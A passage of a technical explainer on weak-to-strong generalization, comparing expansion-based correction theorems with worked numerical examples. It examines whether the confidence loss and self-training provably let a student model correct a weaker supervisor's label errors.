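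The classifier then supervised a new one, which was trained on 10,000 more images per class with a penalty for changing its answer under small, deliberately chosen perturbations. Accuracy rose from 93.74% to 95.69%. The new classifier correctly labeled 67% of the mislabeled images from the search, excluding those almost identical to their starting image. It corrected these images more often the closer they were to their starting image. One would expect this pattern if the corrections come from neighboring images, and it appeared on images outside the self-training set.

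Wei and colleagues also tested the parts of their objective separately on six pairs of image datasets. In each, a model trained on one dataset supplied the labels for another. When the source was handwritten digits and the target was MNIST-M, a visually altered version of them, accuracy on the target developed as follows:

| Training on the target images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (supervisor) | 57.3% |
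| Pseudo-labels only | 60.7% |
| + penalty for inconsistency | 79.8% |
| + perturbations of hidden layers | 81.4% |
| + entropy minimization in place of the labels the student fits worst | 93.8% |

Fitting the labels alone barely helped, while the penalty for inconsistency added 19 points. The last step resembles the confidence loss because the student follows its own prediction where that prediction disagrees most with the label. Each addition raised accuracy on all six pairs, but some gains were much smaller. The penalty for inconsistency added only 0.3 points on the pair that goes from STL-10 photographs to CIFAR-10 photographs. Most of the figures come from a single run, and they are the best accuracies reached during training, which overstates how well all the methods perform.

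Without the pseudo-labels, combining entropy minimization with the consistency penalties gave 28.9% accuracy on MNIST-M, about half the supervisor's, and did worse than the supervisor on five of the six pairs. This suggests that pseudo-labels can do more than name the classes when conditions are less than ideal. It is not a fair test of the label-free theorem, though, because the training still used source labels and set no minimum size for each predicted class.

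A more recent application computes a bound for a trained model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025), which outlines cell nuclei in brain images, uses a related theorem based on expansion between wrongly and correctly labeled examples. The observed error was 17% and the bound was 32%, so the bound held but allowed an error almost twice as high.

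Wei and colleagues explicitly trained the student for consistency in all of their image experiments that worked well. Their theorems use a strict definition of consistency, under which an input fails if even one allowed transformation, out of a possibly vast number, changes the answer. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that students also correct their labels without such training, and they prove bounds for students that are robust only on average. They also point out that if the theorem for wrong labels is adapted directly to supervisors that leave some inputs unlabeled, the missing labels count toward the third of labels that are allowed to be wrong, so the theorem applies only when the supervisor labels at least two thirds of the inputs.

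## What if the student is only robust on average?

R requires the same answer under every allowed transformation, which is especially strict for language models because a question has so many acceptable rewordings. If ten of its words each have one suitable synonym, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the question, including the original. A student that changes its answer at random on one rewording in a thousand is 99.9% consistent, but the chance that at least one of the 1,023 rewordings changes its answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²³, so R is about 64%.

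A real model probably changes its answer mostly on questions it finds hard, which would lower R. But a question with 20 replaceable words has more than a million versions, and the guarantee of Wei and colleagues requires a low R. If c_W is 4 and the supervisor is wrong 25% of the time, a student that contradicts a quarter of the weak labels is guaranteed to improve on them only if R is below about 3%. The confidence loss has no term that rewards consistency, so nothing in it pushes R that low.

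Lang and colleagues prove a correction theorem for students that give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbors, and they also change what has to expand.

### Expansion from correct labels to wrong ones

Within one class, the weak supervisor labels a share ε of the examples wrongly and the rest correctly. Lang and colleagues treat these as two fixed groups because the supervisor gives the same wrong answer whenever it is given the same input. Their theorem holds for any symmetric definition of a neighbor.

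Take a student and collect the correctly labeled examples on which it gives the right answer and is robust, meaning for now that it gives all their neighbors the same answer. Call this set U. If U makes up more than a share q of the correctly labeled examples, expansion requires

(share of wrongly labeled examples with a neighbor in U) > c_L · (share of correctly labeled examples in U).

For instance, if c_L is 0.5 and the student is robustly right on 90% of the correctly labeled examples, more than 45% of the wrongly labeled examples must be neighbors of that set. Because the student is robust on U, it also gives those neighbors the right answer, even though their weak labels are wrong.

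The factors c_L and c_W measure different things, so their values can't be compared. c_W compares a set with its whole neighborhood, which includes the set itself, so it is never below 1. c_L compares shares of two separate groups. It is 0 if the groups have no links, and Lang and colleagues assume it is at most 1 when they derive their simple bound, so 0.8 is high.

The two arguments also differ in direction. Wei and colleagues start from the mistakes the student copied and reason to correctly labeled neighbors, which it would then also get wrong, while Lang and colleagues start from the student's correct answers and reason to the wrongly labeled group.

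### The student is part of the assumption

Wei and colleagues' definition requires every set up to a certain size to expand, including sets that no realistic student would single out. Lang and colleagues require expansion only for sets generated by some student in the hypothesis class, which is the collection of classifiers that the student could become.

If the student is a linear classifier on a frozen model, for example, it can only separate examples with a flat cut through the model's representation. When the representation places the questions that the supervisor mislabels among similar questions that it labels correctly, a cut that classifies the correctly labeled questions correctly will usually do the same for the mislabeled ones. A different representation might have a direction that tracks the supervisor's shortcut, such as the presence of a certain word, and a flat cut along that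 direction reproduces the supervisor's mistakes. The texts and weak labels are the same in both cases, but c_L can be high in the first and zero in the second.

The published version of the paper makes the dependence explicit. Lang and colleagues prove there that the expansion condition fails if any student in the class can match the weak labels exactly. Such a student gives a different answer to every wrongly labeled neighbor of a correctly labeled example, so it isn't robust on any example that has one. The examples on which it is robust have no wrongly labeled neighbors, and their set cannot expand into the other group. (The proof assumes that these examples make up more than a share q. If they don't, the definition requires nothing of them, but the exact copy is then too inconsistent for the theorem to cover.)

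A network of GPT-4's size that is fine-tuned in full can presumably represent the mistakes of a much smaller supervisor, so c_L over everything it could represent is likely to be zero. The theorem is more useful if the class contains only the students that training reaches, which is how Lang and colleagues estimate expansion in a small sentiment experiment. But then the theorem assumes a good part of what needs explaining, namely that starting from a pretrained model and stopping after two passes keeps the student from becoming an exact copy of its supervisor.

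### The correction theorem

Let D be the share of examples in a class on which the student disagrees with the weak labels, and ρ the share on which it is not robust. Both refer to the whole population, so D is the disagreement on new inputs as well, and a student that memorizes its training labels does not automatically have a low D. The theorem has three conditions besides expansion:

- The weak error rate ε is below one half.
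- The minimum size q is below 0.75 · (1 − 2ε).
- The student disagrees with the weak label or is not robust on at most a share (1 − ε + 3εc_L)/4 of the examples.

The student's true error is then at most

D + ε(1 − 1.5c_L) + 2ε/(1 − 2ε) · ρ.

With no assumptions at all, the error could be as high as D + ε. The improvement comes from the 1.5c_L.

For a yes-or-no task, simple bookkeeping explains the bound. Start with the student's disagreements. A corrected weak label is a disagreement but not an error, and a copied mistake is an error but not a disagreement. If the student corrects a share b of the wrong labels, its true error is therefore

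D − εb + ε(1 − b) = D + ε − 2εb.

The bound depends on b. For a fully robust student, expansion makes b at least c_L times the share of correctly labeled examples that the student gets right. The third condition guarantees that this share is at least three quarters, because a student that got fewer right would have more disagreements than the condition allows. The 1.5 in the bound is twice this minimum share.

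Suppose a class has 1,000 questions, 200 of them with a wrong weak label, and c_L is 0.8. Suppose also that a robust student disagrees with 180 of the labels. This is well below the 320 that the third condition allows. The student's error is then at most 0.18 + 0.2 · (1 − 1.2) = 14%, compared with 20% for the supervisor.

Counting directly gives a tighter bound. If the student gets m of the 800 correctly labeled questions wrong, it must correct at least 160 − 0.2m of the 200 wrong labels. Together, these make at least 160 + 0.8m disagreements with the labels. There are only 180 disagreements, so m is at most 25. The student then corrects at least 155 wrong labels and copies at most 45, so it makes at most 70 mistakes, or 7%.

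Lang and colleagues prove this tighter form in their appendix. With c′ = c_L/(1 − ε + εc_L), the error is at most

[D − ε(2c′ − 1) + 2c′ερ] / (1 − 2c′ε).

The tighter form also has a looser condition, which allows the student to disagree with the weak label or fail to be robust on up to a fraction 1 − q − ε of the examples. If c_L is 1 and the student is fully robust, the bound becomes (D − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Lang and colleagues point out that this bound is the classic co-training result for two views that are independent given the label.

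Both forms of the bound rise with D, even when the extra disagreements are all corrections. In the example, a perfect student would contradict all 200 wrong labels, and its tighter bound would be 10%, higher than the 7% for a student that contradicts 180. The bound is calculated from the number of disagreements alone, so it must hold even if some of them are new mistakes. At this error rate, it guarantees a perfect student some improvement only if c_L exceeds about 0.57. With a lower c_L, it guarantees improvement only for students that disagree less with the weak labels.

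### Most neighbors instead of all

So far, a student has been robust on an example only if it gives all the neighbors the same answer as the example. To relax this, let r(x) be the probability that the student gives x and a randomly drawn neighbor of x different answers. The student is η-robust at x if r(x) ≤ η. Setting η to zero brings back the strict requirement. Setting it to 1% allows different answers on at most 1% of x's neighbors, weighted by how often each occurs.

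In the synonym example, about 64% of the questions have at least one rewording that changes the student's answer, so the student fails the strict test on most questions. On nearly all questions, though, no more than 1% of the rewordings change the answer, so the student passes the relaxed test.

In general, average consistency is easier to estimate than r(x) for every question. Markov's inequality, an elementary result about averages, connects the two. Suppose the average of r(x) over the class is at most γ. If a share ρ of the examples had r(x) above η, those examples alone would bring the average above ρη. Hence

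ρ ≤ γ/η.

If a student's answers change for one random neighbor in a thousand on average (γ = 0.1%), the student is 1%-robust on at least 90% of the examples, however unevenly the changes are distributed.

This worst case still loosens both bounds considerably. In the example with 1,000 questions, a ρ of 10% raises the tighter bound from 7% to 12% and the simple bound from 14% to 20.7%, just above the supervisor's own error. The relaxed notion of robustness requires a different definition of expansion, and the 12% and 20.7% figures assume that c_L is still 0.8 under that definition.

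### Links that carry too little weight

If the student can give a few neighbors a different answer, those neighbors could be exactly the ones with wrong weak labels. Ordinary expansion doesn't rule this out, because it counts a wrongly labeled example as reached even if the link to it is negligible.

Lang and colleagues therefore treat the examples as a graph in which every pair of neighbors is linked. The weight of a link is the product of the two examples' probabilities. The robust neighborhood of a set U among the wrongly labeled examples is what remains after deleting as many of those examples as possible without losing more than a share η of the total link weight at U. Robust expansion is the earlier condition with this smaller neighborhood in place of the ordinary one.

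For example, a class could have ten correctly labeled questions that each make up 8% of it and ten wrongly labeled ones that each make up 2%. Every correctly labeled question is a neighbor of itself and of the other nine. In a sparse version of the graph, each correctly labeled question also has one wrongly labeled neighbor, which it shares with no other correctly labeled question. In a dense version, each has all ten wrongly labeled questions as neighbors.

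| With η = 3% | Sparse links | Dense links |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labeled questions as a share of a correct question's neighbors | 2.4% | 20% |
| Wrongly labeled questions in the ordinary neighborhood | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Wrongly labeled questions in the robust neighborhood | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The sparse graph satisfies ordinary expansion for every factor below 1, because any group of correctly labeled questions reaches an equal share of the wrongly labeled ones. But a student could copy all ten mistakes and still be 3%-robust on every correctly labeled question, because the mistakes make up only 2.4% of each such question's neighbors. The robust neighborhood is empty, which correctly indicates that nothing forces the student to correct the mistakes. In the dense graph, copying all ten mistakes would give each correctly labeled question a different answer from 20% of its neighbors,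 far above the 3% limit.

The theorem and its tighter form hold for η-robust students if robust expansion replaces ordinary expansion. Raising η makes more examples count as robust, but it also allows more links to be ignored. If wrongly labeled examples are mixed evenly among the others, they carry a share ε of the link weight, and the robust neighborhood contains about 1 − η/ε of them. With η at 1%, that is 95% for a supervisor with 20% error but only 50% for one with 2% error, so correcting a supervisor's rare mistakes requires a more consistent student.

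### What the weaker requirement costs

The three correction theorems make different demands on the data and the student:

| | Wei and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must expand | Every group up to a share ε of its class | Every group up to half of its subpopulation | Correctly labeled examples that some student gets robustly right |
| Factor required | c_W above 3 | c_W above 1 | c_L above 0, but higher for a useful bound |
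| Limit on weak errors | Below one third in each class | Right answers lead in every subpopulation | Below one half in each class |
| Consistency | Every allowed transformation, with a penalty for failures | Every allowed transformation, with failures on at most a share μ of inputs | Most neighbors, on most examples |

Cai and colleagues make the weakest assumption about expansion but the strongest about the student. Their proof follows answers through a whole subpopulation. Lang and colleagues count only one step, from correctly labeled examples to their wrongly labeled neighbors, so their bound can remain well above zero even for a perfect student.

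The separation error μ doesn't appear in their bound. Overlap between classes still matters, because a student that is right on both sides of a boundary gives different answers to neighbors across it, which makes it less robust. But rare crossings matter much less than in the bound of Wei and colleagues. Suppose 3% of questions have a single rewording, out of a thousand, that accidentally reverses the meaning. This adds eight percentage points to the student's possible error in Wei and colleagues' bound with c_W at 4, but adds nothing to ρ with η at 1%.

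Lang and colleagues also prove a bound for examples that the supervisor leaves unlabeled, an effect they call coverage expansion. If sets of unlabeled examples have enough neighbors among both the correctly and the wrongly labeled examples, a robust student that fits the weak labels well must also do reasonably well on the unlabeled ones. This is relevant to supervisors that apply simple rules or skip inputs they are unsure about. It is of little relevance to the confidence loss, because Burns and colleagues gave every training example a weak label.

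Tolerating occasional inconsistency does not require the new kind of expansion. Lang and colleagues show that a version of Wei and colleagues' theorem also holds for students that are robust only on average, again with robust expansion in place of the ordinary kind. That version needs the student's copied mistakes to have enough correctly labeled neighbors, with an expansion factor (measured as a ratio of shares, like c_L) above ε/(1 − ε). It weights the non-robust share by 2, while the simple bound weights it by 2ε/(1 − 2ε), a smaller weight whenever ε is below one third. The original theorem also has a practical drawback, because its training objective contains c_W and one would have to know how well the data expand before training the student.

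## Do the theorems cover a student that trusts its own predictions?

Wei et al. and Lang et al. prove their theorems for a student that fits fixed weak labels and gives neighboring inputs the same answer. The confidence loss also trains the student to fit weak labels, but it rewards certainty on each example separately, without comparing neighbors. The theorems therefore apply only if this certainty, or something else in training, makes the student's answers consistent across neighbors. Neither paper analyzes the confidence loss, so the calculations below are original unless attributed to a source.

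### The terms side by side

| | Wei and colleagues | Lang and colleagues | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the weak labels | Share of disagreements D, weighted (c + 1)/(c − 1) | Share of disagreements D, weighted 1 | Cross-entropy to the weak label, weighted 1 − λ |
| Other term | Share of inputs R whose answer changes under an allowed transformation, weighted 2c/(c − 1) | Share of inputs ρ whose answer differs from that of too many neighbors, weighted 2ε/(1 − 2ε) | Cross-entropy to the student's own rounded prediction, weighted λ |
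| Inputs compared | An input and its transformed versions | An input and its neighbors | None |

The entries for Lang and colleagues come from their simple error bound because they do not propose a training method. They do suggest choosing the student that best fits the weak labels while staying as robust as possible on the neighborhoods.

Cross-entropy to the weak label is a smooth substitute for counting disagreements, so the losses match in that respect. The self-label term has no such counterpart, because a student never disagrees with its own rounded prediction and the count is zero for every student. With disagreements counted in both terms, the loss is (1 − λ)D, which ranks students exactly as D does. (This assumes a threshold of 0.5. With the batch median as the threshold, a few examples near it can have a self-label that differs from the predicted class.) Self-labels can therefore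 affect the ranking only through how far predictions lie from the threshold, and neither error bound depends on that distance.

Wei and colleagues' guarantee for finite training sets does use the student's own answer. It depends on how securely the student gives every transformed version x′ of a training example the same answer it gave to the original x. The corresponding loss would be CE(p(x′), s(x)), which uses the student's self-label for the original phrasing as the target for the transformed one.

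This small change would connect the loss to Lang and colleagues' theorem. Whenever the student answers x and x′ differently, CE(p(x′), s(x)) is at least log 2, or about 0.69, so dividing its average over random neighbors by 0.69 gives an upper limit on γ, the average inconsistency. For example, an average loss of 0.0069 would guarantee that γ is at most 1%. The actual self-label term, CE(p(x), s(x)), gives no limit on γ.

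### Certainty without consistency

Multiplying all of a student's logits by the same positive number changes none of their signs, so every predicted class stays the same, and so do D, R and ρ. But a large enough multiplier makes the entropy as small as we like. For example, a prediction of 0.6 has a logit of about 0.4 and an entropy of 0.67. Multiplying the logit by 10 raises the prediction to 0.98 and cuts the entropy to 0.09. Even a student that changes its answer on half of all rewordings can therefore be made almost certain of its answers without changing any of them.

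In the full confidence loss, the weak labels limit how far the student's logits can scale up. Suppose every weak label is 0.9 or 0.1 and the student agrees with all of them. Plain cross-entropy is smallest when the student's logits are 2.20 and −2.20. With λ at 0.75, the targets become 0.975 and 0.025, which correspond to logits of 3.66 and −3.66. Multiplying every logit by 1.67 takes the student from one minimum to the other, which makes it more certain without correcting any of its supervisor's mistakes.

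A student can also be consistent without being certain. If it gives every phrasing of a question a probability of 0.55, it is perfectly consistent but almost as uncertain as possible.

Self-labels can even push the predictions for neighboring examples apart. If a student gives two phrasings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the self-label term pushes the first logit up and the second down, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.4. A consistency penalty would draw the two predictions together. Under the confidence loss, the phrasings get the same predicted label only if the weak labels, or updates from other examples through shared parameters, move one of them across the decision threshold.

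### When a margin makes answers consistent

Certainty does lead to consistency if the student's output varies slowly enough. Let v be the fastest rate at which the logit z changes with distance. Within a distance r of x, the logit differs from z(x) by at most vr, so the answer cannot change there if

|z(x)| > vr.

The size of the logit, |z(x)|, is the student's margin at x. If allowed transformations move an input by at most r, then R is no larger than the share of inputs on which |z(x)|/v is at most r. Rewordings have no natural distance, so for them the margin must exceed the largest change in the logit that any acceptable rewording causes. Multiplying all logits by ten also multiplies v by ten, so |z(x)|/v stays the same.

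Wei and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this ratio, called the all-layer margin, which is the smallest combined disturbance to the network's layers that changes its answer. They show that this margin is large when the gap between the highest and second-highest outputs is large compared with the network's sensitivity to changes in its inputs and hidden layers. Enlarging the last layer's weights widens the gap, but it also makes the output more sensitive to those changes. The generalization bound also depends on the size of the weights, so enlarging them is not an easy way to tighten it.

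Training can produce the required margin if something keeps v from growing. For a linear classifier on a frozen representation, with a weight vector of fixed length, v equals that length and |z(x)|/v is the distance from x to the decision boundary. Training cannot scale up this classifier's logits, so it can lower the self-label loss only by moving the boundary away from the examples. If the representation puts different phrasings of a question close together, a boundary far from one phrasing is also far from the others.

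Fine-tuning the whole network has no such built-in constraint. Weight decay and a short training run may constrain v by limiting how far the weights move from their pretrained values, but neither guarantees it. The student could also become more certain by making its output steeper, without making its answers more stable.

A consistency penalty can control v directly, and Wei and colleagues explain why it helps to add a term that rewards certainty. When the student's prediction differs from a pseudo-label, cross-entropy keeps pulling the prediction toward that label. This leaves the prediction uncertain, so a small change to the input can flip it. For this reason, the last step of their MNIST-M experiment dropped the pseudo-labels that the student fit worst and minimized entropy on those examples instead, which raised accuracy further.

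Self-labels could serve the same purpose. Suppose a student gives a probability of 0.6 (a logit of 0.41) to an example with a weak label of 0.1. Plain cross-entropy pulls the prediction down toward the weak label. With λ at 0.75, the confidence loss instead pulls it up to 0.775 (a logit of 1.24). If v is unchanged, the margin triples on the kind of example that the weak label would have destabilized. This is the strongest theoretical case for the confidence loss, but Wei and colleagues' experiment supports it only for a student already trained for consistency.

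### What extra disagreement has to buy

Students trained with the confidence loss contradict their supervisors more often than naive students do, which raises D. By Wei and colleagues' lemma, a student's true error is at most

(c + 1)/(c − 1) · D + 2c/(c − 1) · R − ε.

When c is 4, the bound is 1.67D + 2.67R − ε. If the disagreement D rises by 10 percentage points, the bound rises by 16.7 points, and R must fall by 6.25 points to cancel the increase. In general, R must fall by (c + 1)/(2c) times the increase in D to keep the bound unchanged. This factor is about 0.67 when c is close to 3 and approaches 0.5 as c grows.

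Lang and colleagues' bounds charge more. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 25% of a class. Ten more points of disagreement then require at least the following improvements:

| Bound | Required fall |
|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, c = 4 | 6.25 points in R |
| Lang and colleagues, simple form | 10 points in ρ |
| Lang and colleagues, tighter form, c_L = 0.8 | 24 points in ρ |

The last requirement is especially hard to meet because ρ can be much smaller than R. A student that is already robust on 90% of examples can lower ρ by at most 10 points, so its tighter bound must get worse if its disagreement rises by 10 points.

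The extra disagreements raise the bound even when they aren't mistakes. Suppose a class has 1,000 questions, 250 of them with wrong weak labels, and c is 4. A naive student corrects 200 of the wrong labels, copies the other 50 and makes no mistakes of its own. If each copied mistake is surrounded by questions the student answers correctly, and 5% of its answers are inconsistent as a result, its true error is 5% and its bound is 21.7%.

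If the confidence loss leads the student to correct the last 50 mistakes and also removes the inconsistency, D rises from 20% to 25%, R falls from 5% to zero, and the bound drops to 16.7%. If D rises to 25% but R stays at 5%, the bound rises to 30%, which is higher than the supervisor's error. Corrections therefore lower the bound only if they also make the student more consistent. At this error rate and c = 4, a student that contradicts 30% or more of the weak labels is not guaranteed to improve on the supervisor, even if R is zero.

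Lang and colleagues' simple bound is particularly hard on a student that gets everything right. Such a student contradicts every wrong weak label and no others, so D equals ε. If it is also fully robust, the bound becomes

ε + ε(1 − 1.5c_L) = ε(2 − 1.5c_L).

Even with c_L at its maximum of 1, this is half the supervisor's error. The simple bound guarantees this student an improvement only if c_L exceeds two thirds. Putting the same values into the tighter form gives

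2ε(1 − ε)(1 − c_L)/(1 − ε − εc_L),

which is zero when c_L is 1. The error of ε/2 that remains in the simple bound is therefore a product of the simplification and not a real limit on correction. With weaker expansion, though, the tighter form is still far above zero.

Lang and colleagues' measurements from a sentiment experiment illustrate both cases. For negative reviews, 11% of the weak labels were wrong and c_L was 0.848. The simple bound on a perfect, fully robust student's error would be 8.0%, and the tighter bound would be 3.7%. For positive reviews, 33% of the weak labels were wrong and c_L was 0.497. The simple theorem would not cover even a perfect student on these reviews, because it allows disagreement with the weak labels on at most 29% of the examples. The tighter bound would be 44%, which is higher than the supervisor's error. Training that raised D toward its ideal value would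 therefore not guarantee that the student beats the supervisor on positive reviews, however accurate the student became.

### Self-labels as repeated rounds

The confidence loss computes new self-labels at every step, so a student's predictions supervise its later ones. Wei and colleagues note that entropy minimization is, in certain settings, equivalent to pseudo-labeling with labels updated at every iteration. Their theorem, however, covers a single round with a fixed labeler. One can try to extend it by letting the student from each round supply the labels for the next. If c stays fixed and every round meets the theorem's conditions, the error εₙ after round n satisfies

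εₙ₊₁ ≤ 2/(c − 1) · εₙ + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

When c is above 3, repeating this brings the bound ever closer to

2cμ/(c − 3).

With c at 4, the distance to this floor shrinks by a third in each round. Starting from a supervisor that is wrong 25% of the time, the bounds are:

| Rounds | μ = 0 | μ = 1% | μ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 19.3% | 24.7% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 15.6% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 10.2% | 24.1% |
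| Limit | 0% | 8% | 24% |

Repetition helps a lot if no transformation crosses a class boundary, but hardly at all if 3% of inputs have a transformation that does. Keeping c fixed is pessimistic because smaller sets of mistakes often expand by a larger factor. In Wei and colleagues' Gaussian example with the larger radius, the factor is 6 for sets of up to 16% of a class. Setting c to 6 lowers the floor from 8μ to 4μ, but the floor stays above 2μ however large c is.

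Each round would have to meet these conditions:

- The current labels are wrong on less than a third of every class.
- Every set up to the size of the largest class error rate expands by a factor above 3.
- The new student minimizes the full objective, including R, against the current labels.
- Its agreement and consistency carry over from the training examples to unseen inputs.

One successful round does not guarantee that the next will succeed, because the theorem bounds only the student's average error. An average error of 16.7% over two equal classes could mean no errors in one class and 33.3% in the other. The labels for the next round would then violate the first condition.

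Generalization is also harder to prove after the first round, because the standard bounds assume the labeler is fixed before the training examples are drawn. A student's self-label for an example it has already trained on depends on that example. Burns and colleagues made two passes through the data, so every self-label in the second pass has this dependence. A proof would need new unlabeled examples for each round, or a bound that holds for every labeler training might produce.

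The confidence loss fails the third condition outright, because it does not include R. The importance of R is clearest for a student that simply repeats the labels it receives. This student has D = 0, and the lemma then implies that its inconsistency is at least (c − 1)/c times its error. With c at 4 and an error of 25%, at least 18.75% of inputs must have an unstable answer. In the theorem's objective, repeating the labels therefore costs at least 2ε. The true labeling costs less than

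(c + 1)/(c − 1) · ε + 2c/(c − 1) · μ,

and this is no more than 2ε as long as ε is at least 2cμ/(c − 3). That is the same floor as before. Above it, the consistency term makes it more expensive to repeat the errors than to correct them.

If we remove the consistency term R and let the student supply the labels, it can fit them perfectly in every round without changing any answer. The real confidence loss also keeps the original weak labels in the target, but these push the student toward the error where the supervisor is wrong and the student is right. Where both make the same mistake, the weak labels contain it too, so they cannot replace R as a reason to correct it.

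### The role of class balance

The balanced threshold in the confidence loss and the class-frequency floor in Wei and colleagues' label-free theorem are different ways to guard against a student that answers "positive" to everything.

With the balanced threshold, half of each batch receives a negative self-label whatever the student predicts. The self-label term averages 2.31 for a student that gives every example a 0.99 probability of being positive, compared with 0.69 for a student that gives every example 0.5. The term therefore penalizes collapsing to one class. The weak-label term also penalizes collapse, but it has only a third of the self-label term's weight in the largest students.

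The label-free theorem requires the student to assign more than a minimum share of inputs to each class, and that minimum is a multiple of the student's inconsistency, R. When c_W is 1.5, the multiple is 4, so a student with an R of 2% must assign more than 8% of inputs to each class. In a binary task, the smaller predicted class covers at most half of the inputs, so the theorem can't apply to a student with an R of 12.5% or more. When c_W is 2 or higher, this limit is 25%.

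The balanced threshold sets no such limit. A student that tossed a coin to answer each phrasing could satisfy it, although its answers would be neither consistent nor accurate. In the theorem, balance only prevents collapse. Low inconsistency and an expanding population make the student's groups match the true classes.

The floor is also more flexible than the threshold when classes are unequal. If only 10% of answers are positive, a student with an R of 2% can still label every answer correctly and stay above the floor of 8%. A threshold that makes half of the self-labels positive would mislabel at least 40% of examples. Burns and colleagues largely avoided this problem by balancing their datasets. For other tasks, they suggest taking the share of positives from the weak labels, which makes the threshold depend on the supervisor's bias. If the supervisor calls 20% of answers positive when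 only 10% are, at least 10% of examples get a wrong self-label, even if the student ranks every positive above every negative.

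## What is proved about entropy minimization itself?

A balanced threshold stops a student from giving every example the same answer, but it does not make the answers right. Some theorems show that a classifier can become more accurate by training on its own answers, with no consistency term and no new labels. They describe how a linear classifier changes with each training step when the data form a few clusters. The outcome depends on how good the classifier is at the start. The worked examples below are original calculations.

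The theorems cover a loss close to the self-label term of the confidence loss. With a threshold of 0.5, the cross-entropy between a prediction and its rounded version is log(1 + e^(−|z|)), where z is the logit. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) analyzes gradient descent on this loss for a linear classifier with a fixed-length weight vector.

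### A classifier that corrects itself

Suppose film reviews have two features. A sentiment score averages 2 for positive reviews and −2 for negative ones, and a length score averages 0 for both. Each score follows a bell curve around its average, with a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier is a direction w of length 1 and calls a review x positive if w·x is above zero. The best direction uses only sentiment and is wrong on 2.3% of reviews. A direction 60° away from it, mostly toward length, is wrong on 15.9%.

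Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, analyze a simple way to retrain such a classifier. It labels a batch of unlabeled examples, flips the sign of every example it called negative, and takes the average as its new direction. With unlimited data, that average is

(1 − 2e)·μ + 2φ(a)·w,

where μ = (2, 0) is the center of the positive cluster, e is the classifier's error, a = w·μ is the distance from that center to the boundary, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The second term repeats the old direction. The first points in the true direction as long as e is below one half.

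Here e is 0.159 and a is 1, so the new direction is 0.68μ + 0.48w. Wrong labels shrink the μ term but don't change its direction. The new direction is 15° from the best one and has an error of 2.6%. Another round reduces the angle to 1°. Even a classifier that starts with 45% error gets to 27% after one round and 4% after two.

With limited data, the average also contains random error. Oymak and Gulcu calculate its effect exactly and find that self-training helps only if the number of unlabeled examples exceeds a threshold, which depends on the noise and the starting classifier. Discarding the least confident examples can lower that threshold. In their simulations with 400 features, three rounds with new examples did noticeably better than many rounds with the same ones. Training with the confidence loss uses new examples throughout the first pass through the data and reuses them in the second.

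### A classifier that locks onto the wrong feature

Now suppose half of the reviews in each class are short blurbs, with an average length score of −3, and half are essays, with an average of 3. Length still doesn't predict sentiment. This time the classifier starts only 26° from the best direction, which again gives an error of 15.9%.

| Round | Length has no clusters: angle | Error | Length clusters at ±3: angle | Error |
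|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60° | 15.9% | 26° | 15.9% |
| 1 | 15° | 2.6% | 33° | 24.5% |
| 2 | 1° | 2.3% | 51° | 43.0% |
| 3 | 0° | 2.3% | 81° | 49.8% |

The second classifier ends up separating blurbs from essays. Almost all of its early mistakes are positive blurbs that it calls negative and negative essays that it calls positive. The reviews it calls negative are therefore shorter on average, and retraining on them increases the weight on length.

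Its confidence still rises. The average distance between a review and the boundary grows from 2.0 to 3.0, compared with 1.2 to 2.0 for the classifier that corrects itself. Oymak and Gulcu illustrate the same problem with classes separated along one axis and a wider gap along another. Without labels, self-training cannot determine that the wider gap is the wrong one. The face photographs that cluster by person instead of expression are a natural example.

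How accurate the classifier must be at the start depends on how far apart the misleading clusters are:

| Average length scores | Starting errors from which the classifier recovers |
|---|---|
| 0, or ±1 | Any below 50% |
| ±2 | Below 25% |
| ±3 | Below 10% |
| ±5 | None, if the classifier gives length any weight at all |

Whether entropy minimization corrects a classifier's errors or reinforces them therefore depends on two conditions. The first is that confidence tracks correctness, so that right answers outnumber wrong ones at every distance from the boundary, and increasingly so farther away. This is enough when the rest of the data is featureless noise, as in the example without length clusters. But the classifier that started at 26° also met this condition and still got worse.

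The other condition is that the misleading feature must influence the classifier less than the true one. When the clusters are at ±2, the break-even point is where the two influences are equal. At ±3, sentiment has to move a review's score nearly twice as far as length does, so the classifier can end up relying on a misleading feature even when that feature starts out with less influence.

### The guarantees and their price

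*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Yining Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020), which Burns and colleagues cite, proves that self-training can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading feature. The classifier first learns from labeled data where a feature such as color happens to match the class. It then trains with the loss exp(−|z|) on unlabeled data where the feature no longer matches the class.

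Chen and colleagues use this loss as a convenient substitute for entropy, but its gradient with respect to the logit is closer to that of a self-label. The gradient is always between one and two times as large as the self-label's, including near the decision boundary, where the gradient of entropy vanishes.

In the proof, the misleading feature spreads out predictions that would otherwise be the same. Far from the boundary, the loss curve is convex, so this spread raises the average loss and training reduces the spread. Near the boundary, the spread lowers the loss by moving predictions away from zero, so training increases the spread. The misleading feature's influence therefore shrinks only if the true feature gives confident predictions on enough examples.

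If the classifier completely ignores the true feature, its weight on the misleading feature grows. Good initial accuracy alone does not prevent this growth. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the classifier is right about most examples, but so confidently that they have almost no effect on training, while a few uncertain examples push it in the wrong direction. They rule out this case by assuming that the true feature's clusters have smooth, bell-like shapes, which provides examples at intermediate levels of confidence.

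Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, consider data that change over time, such as school portraits from successive decades. The classifier labels each new batch of data and retrains on it. The four sets of results compare as follows:

| | Data | Loss | Starting classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | One round cluster per class | Logistic or exponential, applied to the classifier's own labels | Error below a fixed constant | Error as close as desired to the best possible |
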